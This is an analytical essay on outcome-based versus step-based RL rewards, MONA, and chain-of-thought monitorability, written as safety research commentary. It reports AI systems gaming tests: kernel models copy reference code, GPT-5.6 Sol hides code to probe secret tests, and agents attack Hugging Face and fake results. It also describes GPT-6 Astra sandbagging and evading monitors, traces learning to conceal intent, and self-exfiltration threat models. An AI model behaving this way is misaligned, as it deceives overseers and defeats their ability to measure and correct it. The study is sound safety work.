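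### Can step feedback still match this?

Other developers adopted the method quickly. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, and one of those models, Skywork OR-1, was beating DeepSeek's on AIME by May. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), published after the R1 research appeared in *Nature*, quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential". By 2026, testers were measuring reasoning models on software tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

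This evidence counts against the claim that step feedback can perform as well as outcome feedback, at least in maths and competitive programming. The only developer to describe both approaches at this scale kept the outcome rewards and dropped the step rewards. If human judgement of each step were equally effective, someone would probably have trained a comparable model that way by now, but no such model seems to be public.

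But the evidence is less direct than it looks. Developers could easily check answers with a program but had no equally easy way to check steps, so outcome training had an advantage partly because it was easier to do. The PRMs that DeepSeek tried also scored whether steps were correct, not how useful they were likely to be, and nobody has published a large reasoning model trained with MONA's kind of approval. Outcome training has proved very hard to beat when answers are checkable, but the results so far don't show how much performance a developer would lose by using a well-built step reward instead.

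A developer can also combine outcome rewards with checks on the steps, as the controlled chess and maths experiments of 2026 did without losing accuracy. For someone who wants sound reasoning and doesn't mind how credit is assigned, this is probably better than giving up outcome rewards altogether. But it doesn't address tampering, because later rewards still count towards earlier steps.

### Cheating during training

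Lambert says most developers don't add a learned reward model to verifiable rewards, and considers models "robust to over-optimization in these domains". This seems largely right for maths, where a model has few ways to give the correct answer without solving the problem, apart from luck and bad reasoning. Software tests are easier to pass without a correct solution.

*Kevin* (2025) describes training models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. For each task, the model received a working reference version from PyTorch, a standard software library, and had to write a faster replacement. An early 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference or wrapped it in an error-handling statement, so it submitted working code without having written a kernel.

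The researchers attribute this to how the algorithm weighs rewards. Cheating tends to appear when the task is too hard for the model. If every honest kernel in a group fails, the copied ones may be the only answers with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then gives them a large advantage. In a group of sixteen with a single cheat, that advantage would be the +3.87 calculated above, and the model would learn almost nothing from the fifteen honest failures except to avoid them.

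A stronger starting model helped but didn't solve the problem. On tasks that required merging several operations into one fast kernel, the 32-billion-parameter model merged only the trivial operations and left the compute-heavy one that was worth speeding up in PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's operators, which dealt only with the cheat they had spotted.

A model can copy a reference solution in a single response, so MONA would not prevent it, but a judge who read the code would probably catch it.

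### Cheating that spoiled a measurement

The most prominent case of 2026 involves GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI reasoning model. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

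METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

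| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the test can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which implies that the model cheated in every run METR had of those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR believes the model is not far beyond its best competitors. The usual method puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, and behind Claude Mythos.

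Reward hacking is already a practical problem, even for people with no interest in the long-term safety argument. A company with a three-day programming job would want to know whether this model can do it, but a test designed to measure this produced estimates ranging from a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks.

METR cautions that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate, so a rate measured with one set of instructions may not apply to another. It also notes that the rate includes only the cheating it detected. OpenAI had the right to review the evaluation before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its conclusions as a result.

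METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model cheated much less, since that model might have learned in training to avoid detection, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab.

In a more serious incident in July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

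### Whether outcome training is to blame

These cases fit the 2022 advice to use outcome-based feedback only for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. Checking a boxed maths answer comes close to such a measure, and training on it has produced strong models with no comparable record of tampering. Tests for long pieces of software are much less complete, and developers and testers keep finding models that pass them without doing the task.

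The GPT-5.6 Sol results also look more like multi-step hacks than the kernel example does. Hiding code in an intermediate submission helps only if the model gets information back and uses it later. With myopic optimization, the reward for that first submission would depend only on an overseer's judgment of it at the time, and most programmers would object to code that searches for the secret tests.

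But a match with the prediction is weak evidence about what caused the behaviour. METR observed the model in an evaluation after training, when it was no longer being rewarded. The model may have cheated because outcome training had rewarded similar behaviour, but it may also have picked up the idea from text about hacking and testing, or misread instructions that didn't clearly rule out a shortcut. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training to distinguish these explanations. If the training included step-level rewards, the model isn't a clean example of outcome training.

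METR's experiment lacks a comparison model. Ideally, a developer would train two copies of one base model on the same long software tasks, rewarding one for final results and the other according to an overseer's approval of each step, then count how often each cheats on new tasks. The two copies would need to be about equally capable, because a weak model may cheat less only because it fails to find the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on two-step tasks, so their experiments provide better evidence about causes than METR's does, even though METR's model and tasks are far more realistic.

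The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to reinforcement learning. The article also mentions a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including faking results and covering their tracks. These incidents cannot be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents did in total. An investigation with access to training records could check whether the same kinds of cheating earned reward during training and became more common as a result.

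### Tasks without a checkable answer

Most useful work doesn't end in an answer that a program can check, and developers have extended outcome rewards to some of it by replacing the program with a judge. The smallest change is to have a language model decide whether an answer matches a known one. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V3 when selecting training examples for R1, so it could include questions whose correct answers can be worded in several ways. The team considers this about as resistant to reward hacking as fixed rules if the answer is a phrase or a sentence. They don't think it extends well to essays or open-ended questions, where people disagree about what a correct answer is.

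For loosely defined tasks, R1's last stage of training used reward models that predict which response people would prefer. The helpfulness score covered only the final summary, not the reasoning behind it. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that relying on reinforcement learning alone for these tasks can lead to reward hacking, which is partly why DeepSeek kept a large amount of imitation in the training.

A graded rubric lies between an automatic check and a general impression of quality. The developer writes a list of criteria, a model marks each one, and the weighted total becomes the reward. A rubric for a literature review might give 0.4 for covering the main studies, 0.3 for reporting their sample sizes correctly and 0.3 for drawing a conclusion that follows from them. A review that did the first two and then overstated its conclusion would earn 0.7. (These numbers are invented.)

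DeepSeek's later maths model, DeepSeekMath-V2, was trained in a similar way, with a verifier that graded whole proofs by written standards. But a literature review is harder to grade than a proof, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof rigorous. A model could satisfy the first criterion by citing studies that don't exist, unless the grader looked them up. A rubric makes the judge's standards explicit, but another model can still learn to fool the judge, which is itself a model.

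Rubrics also make the two kinds of feedback harder to distinguish. Developers can't train on the real outcome of a thirty-year policy forecast, because it won't be known for thirty years. A rubric for the forecast has to reward what looks like good forecasting now, such as using relevant base rates and considering what would change the conclusion. The judge therefore assesses the quality of the work before the outcome is known, which is what Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted from process-based feedback. This assessment is as limited by the judge's understanding as an overseer's approval would be. On tasks like this, outcome training has no answer key to give it an advantage. The two approaches still differ in how much work the model does before anyone judges it, and in whether the final mark then counts towards every step.

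## Whether to train on a model's written reasoning, and where DeepMind stands

A developer who rewards only final results still has to decide whether training should ignore the reasoning trace or reward some kinds of reasoning and penalise others. In 2022 the safety argument was for rewarding good steps, which Uesato and colleagues expected to keep a model's reasoning within what people can follow. By 2025 many safety researchers, including some who had worked on DeepMind's plan, were warning that training on the trace could make it less informative.

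### How ungraded reasoning became useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out this warning. Its authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They include Rohin Shah (a senior author), Victoria Krakovna, David Lindner and Geoffrey Irving, who was by then at the UK AI Security Institute.

Korbak and colleagues' paper is about monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's trace and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. This can work because models often state such intentions openly. The paper gives "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as examples of what models have written.

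They attribute this openness to outcome-based training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training changes the trace only in ways that help the model reach that answer, and the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. By contrast, developers train everything an ordinary chatbot writes, including its reasoning steps, to look helpful and harmless. A reasoning model's trace may therefore contain things that training would penalise in its visible answers.

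Uesato and colleagues saw this lack of filtering as a fault of outcome feedback, but it is an advantage for monitoring, provided that the model keeps reasoning in readable language. Written reasoning is also used differently now. In 2022 the written solution was the product, which a pupil or researcher would read and rely on. A reasoning model's trace is more like rough work that the user often never sees, and a developer checking for problems would rather see it uncorrected.

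Model architecture is another reason to expect useful information in the trace. Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks in which the calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so a long enough chain of dependent calculations has to pass through the trace at some point. People can usually understand the trace because models learn from human text first and tend to keep using words in their ordinary meanings.

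None of this guarantees that a monitor will catch misbehaviour. A model could give words private meanings, or write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest internally. On an easy task it doesn't need the trace, so writing anything revealing is only a tendency, which training could change. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as an AI secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require long planning, but they leave open whether all of them do.

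### Correct reasoning and harmless-looking reasoning

Korbak and colleagues use "process supervision" for any training that directly shapes the reasoning trace, such as rewarding valid steps, brevity or a certain style, or penalising offensive content. The risks of such training differ a lot depending on what the developer rewards.

| What training rewards in the trace | Possible benefit | Possible loss |
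|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | Written reasoning becomes more accurate | The model may leave out doubts and false starts |
| Harmless-looking thoughts | The model may reason more safely | Misbehaviour may continue with less sign of it |
| Nothing | A monitor may see what the model intends | The reasoning may be unsound or drift away from readable language |

The case for rewarding correct steps is fairly good where something reliable can check them, as in the 2026 chess experiment. But such a reward covers only what the model writes down. A model can avoid a penalty for "2 days in a day" by reasoning properly or by leaving the line out. A reasoning model would also lose reward for writing down a wrong idea it later dropped, even though a monitor might have learned something from it. The maths experiments can't show how much this matters, because the models in them had almost nothing to hide.

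Rewarding harmless-looking thoughts is riskier. *CoT Monitoring* reports that penalising suspicious thoughts has led models to conceal their intent while continuing to misbehave. DeepMind's main account of its safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends monitoring a system during training, but suggests that developers may want to avoid using the monitor's verdict as a reward, because the system might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The document cites MONA's loan experiment as an example of hidden information emerging under a penalty, although the accidental run with the penalty reversed suggests that the penalty was not the cause in that case.

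Training can still put pressure on the trace when the reward leaves it out. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the trace too. If the people who rate answers can see the traces, the traces may influence their ratings. Developers may also monitor traces to find and repair tasks that models have learned to exploit. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose traces don't reveal their exploits.

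Heavy outcome training may also make traces harder to read, since it rewards any reasoning that helps reach the right answer, readable or not. R1-Zero's mixing of languages is the best-known example. R1's training included a small reward for keeping to one language, which counts as direct supervision of the trace under the broad definition, though it seems a mild kind.

Despite their warning, Korbak and colleagues think process supervision might make models reason more safely and might help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They say a developer could reasonably accept slightly less monitorable traces in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They also worry that a firm promise to protect traces in their current form could rule out such improvements.

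MONA need not conflict with the warning either. Its steps can be actions, such as an email or a piece of code, and an overseer can judge a proposed action without grading the reasoning behind it. Byrnes complained that each step in process-based supervision is the product of thinking that nobody sees. But the separation between thinking and action becomes an advantage if a monitor reads the thinking and the reward doesn't depend on it, because the monitor might notice the model planning to impress its overseer. Training would still put indirect pressure on the reasoning, since it reinforces whatever reasoning led to approved actions.

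The conflict arises when the steps are lines of the trace. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post proposed having raters mark down any leap they can't follow. This could keep the reasoning readable, but it is the kind of direct pressure that the 2025 paper advises developers to be careful with.

### Measuring what traces reveal

Researchers measure several properties of a reasoning trace, and a trace can have one without another. A trace is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. An unfaithful trace can still be useful to a monitor if it contains enough clues.

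In a common test of faithfulness, researchers give a model a question with a hint that reveals the answer. If the model uses the hint, they check whether its trace shows this. Korbak and colleagues cite several faithfulness studies, including one by Anthropic, as evidence that traces represent a model's reasoning incompletely.

They also point out that most of these tests use simple questions, and that the tests don't separate tasks that require the model to reason in writing from tasks where it merely tends to. Copying a hinted answer takes very little thought, so a model that fails to mention the hint has not shown that it could carry out a long plan without writing any of it down. Poor results on hint tests therefore give more reason to worry about small shortcuts than about elaborate schemes.

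*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier approach, in which a language model scores each trace for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains the reasoning someone would need to reach the answer. Any capable language model can do this with a suitable prompt, so a developer could track both scores regularly. The scores are only proxies for monitorability, though, because a trace could be clear and complete without showing how the model reached its answer.

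OpenAI built a larger set of tests, described in *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, that directly measure how well a monitor can work out what a model did. OpenAI reported that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully.

OpenAI also found that a developer can use more computing power to make a model easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger model that thinks briefly, and it is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power a "monitorability tax". Asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also improved monitoring.

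The result about reinforcement learning suggests that the fear from 2022, that outcome training would select for reasoning nobody can follow, had not come true by the time of the paper, at least at OpenAI. But the result is an average. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that monitorability fell on some tasks during the training of the two models the team followed, o3 and GPT-5.1. On hard science questions with hints, for example, the traces got shorter and revealed less. This fits the idea that a trace is most reliable when the task can't be done without it.

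### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

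The greater control matters because it weakens a safeguard that OpenAI had welcomed in an earlier post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A model has more difficulty keeping a plan out of its trace when it can't easily choose what appears there.

OpenAI cautions against overinterpreting the results, which come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. Such tests show ability rather than inclination. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

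That last comparison is hard to interpret alongside the first. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on traces, a model with less revealing traces would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. METR anticipated this difficulty when it tested Sol, and said it would worry more if a later model cheated much less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

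Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence what caused the drop. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, but a difference in length is unlikely to be the full explanation. In *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the technology site The Stack quotes Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model, as reporting significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Astra's traces therefore seem to be less revealing even when they are as long as Sol's.

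Another possibility is the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in a design called a looped transformer, so some of its reasoning steps never appear in natural language. Passing information through the same layers more than once lets a model do more reasoning steps in sequence before it has to write anything. This weakens the technical argument that long reasoning should show up in the trace. Korbak and colleagues had listed new architectures among the main threats to monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the first press report on the technique had caused undue alarm.

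According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary on the system card, OpenAI maintains that the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to recurrent depth, but the commentator doubts this. More outcome training, training on the outputs of earlier models, or greater general ability might also have contributed. Separating these effects would require comparing versions of the model that differ in only one respect. Until someone publishes such comparisons, Astra shows that readable traces can become less informative, but not that rewarding outcomes is the reason.

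### Keeping graders away from the trace

OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading reasoning traces during reinforcement learning. It restated this policy in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT stands for chain of thought), after discovering that it had accidentally broken it while training several models. For part of that training, the language models that score attempts could read the traces. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability.

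Anthropic has had the same problem more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the earlier error.

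OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses how strong the evidence is. OpenAI's two main observations were that access to the traces had no easily measured effect on graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the monitorability score unaffected.

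The reviewer thinks this rules out a large effect but could miss a narrow one. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, so the penalty would apply to about 15 episodes in every million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. In a very large training run, 15 in a million might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes. Its traces would otherwise look the same, so the monitorability score would not change.

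The reviewer puts the chance of this general kind of suppression at perhaps 3% and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. Even if suppression had occurred, the model's trace would probably still show a harmful action while the model was taking it, but the developer would have lost an early warning about the model's goals.

Redwood Research also thinks it would be a mistake to focus too much on this one error. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, and the new models may inherit habits of reasoning that reveal less. Training pressure on final answers can also affect the traces. Either of these may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. A developer could therefore never grade a trace and still end up with traces that reveal less over time, so regular measurement is at least as important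 as the rule against grading them.

Measuring monitorability has become more common. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use and has added results to the system cards of several older models. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the discussion of monitorability in recent system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

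### What happened to the idea in DeepMind's strategy

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which DeepMind published in April 2025, gives process-based feedback a smaller role than Krakovna's slides did and divides the idea in two.

Process-based supervision appears in a passage about getting more information out of limited human feedback. The stated benefit is efficiency, because marking each step of a long task shows which steps were good, so the system learns faster. The passage cites MONA and OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* together, although Shah had wanted MONA to separate the safety idea from other work called process supervision.

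The safety idea appears under "limited optimization", one of several "safer design patterns". These are among the document's "enablers", so the idea went from being a component of the earlier plan to supporting other components. This change may not mean much, since the two plans are organised differently and neither gives budgets. But the document is clearer that most of the work on improving human oversight will be on debate between AI systems.

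The document is more favourable to MONA than to other ways of limiting optimisation, such as having an agent take the first action that seems good enough or choose at random from the top few per cent. It says these methods would probably reduce the agent's performance too much, because they apply to everything it does. MONA limits only how far ahead training optimises, and the document suggests that overseers might be able to judge well which actions to approve, even for superhuman systems.

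The document also calls MONA a "notable exception" among approaches otherwise untested in frontier AI systems. That is generous, given that the language-model experiments used one of Google's lighter models on two-step tasks. The document's call for more research on whether the method can be made competitive better describes where things stood.

### Advice against using MONA yet

Farquhar and colleagues, who designed MONA, called it "probably unnecessary" for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring and detection of reward hacking first. Developers could probably still notice hacks and fix them before they did catastrophic harm.

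They expect this to change as systems become more capable, particularly if agents can copy themselves. Developers might then miss important hacks, or find that an agent had spread too widely to repair or was actively preventing repairs. At that point, MONA might be necessary, though still not sufficient. MONA might be worth using earlier if even rare disguised failures of a safety property would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

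They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic. The antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones, and the training similarly removes the visible failures and leaves the hidden ones. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers who don't plan to adopt MONA should not combine a monitor-like reward with ordinary RL over a whole task unless they are willing to tolerate encoded reasoning. This is close to the warning about training on traces, but developers could still use the monitor's score if they gave up credit for later rewards.

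In early 2025, in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah gave a simpler reason for not using MONA yet. Shah wrote that there was little serious reward hacking, let alone hacking over several steps, so a developer would be accepting lower measured reward for little benefit. By the summer of 2026, cheating was common enough in one leading model to spoil METR's attempt to measure its abilities.

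The MONA paper's first recommendation was better monitoring, and much of the cheating METR saw was open enough to catch, so this doesn't mean developers should switch to MONA now. But that recommendation depends on monitors continuing to work, and OpenAI's results for Astra make that less certain. Developers look closer to needing something like MONA than they did when the paper came out, although nobody has shown that it works on the kind of long software task where the cheating occurs.

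A commenter asked Shah why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it could produce capable agents. As an employee of one of those companies, he was reluctant to speculate publicly. But he said he could suggest ways for any leading lab to achieve its goals better, even its goals for capability alone. On that view, nobody using MONA is only weak evidence that it would perform badly.

Farquhar wrote in the post that DeepMind would continue the work and might hire people to study such designs and their trade-offs. He hoped a coalition might form behind AI that is good enough to give people what they want without optimising as hard as possible. But the core team moved on, and Heath's small follow-up in 2026 came from outside the company.

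### The argument over what was abandoned

The fullest exchange about what became of the idea took place in an online discussion of the 2025 position paper. A commenter argued that the safety community had once agreed to prioritize process-based over outcome-based reinforcement learning, and quoted statements from all three leading laboratories. Anthropic made the strongest statement, that process-oriented learning might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level.

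The commenter thought the idea had gone out of fashion mainly because outcome training worked better. The feared consequences had also been mild so far. Outcome-trained models often hacked their rewards, but their reasoning traces usually still showed what they were doing.

The commenter argued that developers face strong pressure to break a safety commitment when doing so improves capabilities or poses no immediate danger. Developers would probably break a rule against training on traces as soon as doing so became substantially useful, and readable traces might disappear within a few years. The commenter therefore advised building in legitimate ways to revise such commitments, and praised the position paper for asking developers to weigh the downsides instead of setting a fixed rule.

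Shah disputed the history. He estimated that perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind, out of thousands, had been keen on process-based reinforcement learning for safety reasons. He recalled that many people at OpenAI had favoured outcome-based training, also for safety, to keep pressure off the chain of thought. He would also be surprised if process-based training had been central at Anthropic, despite its published statement. Another participant remembered it similarly, and added that mixing the two kinds of training would be bad and that process-based training would not be competitive.

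Shah is probably right that there was no agreed limit for anyone to violate. His estimate fits Krakovna's summary, which did not count process-based feedback among her team's particularly big bets. But the commenter's main point doesn't depend on anyone having broken a promise. Developers adopted outcome training because it performed well, before anyone had tested the safety argument on capable systems. OpenAI's release of Astra is more ambiguous. The model's traces were less informative, but OpenAI measured and published the drop, which is much of what the position paper had asked for.

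Shah wrote that he was "still personally keen on process-based RL" and pointed to MONA as the most direct experimental work on the safety idea behind it. He said he would never have opposed outcome rewards on short tasks with verifiable results. He cared much more about which kind of feedback developers use on long tasks with vague success criteria. He saw some signs that they would keep using outcome-based training there too, but did not consider the matter settled, since reasoning models had existed for only about a year.

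His view is personal, and others who take the same risks seriously would focus on other work. In a separate discussion of MONA, one commenter considered the AI systems that laboratories might soon use to speed up safety research many times over, and guessed that they would not have long-term reward hacking that people fail to notice. If developers are willing to give up some performance for safety, the commenter would rather they used weaker models where possible, or safeguards designed to hold even if a model is misaligned. The commenter's advice would be different if MONA barely reduced performance.
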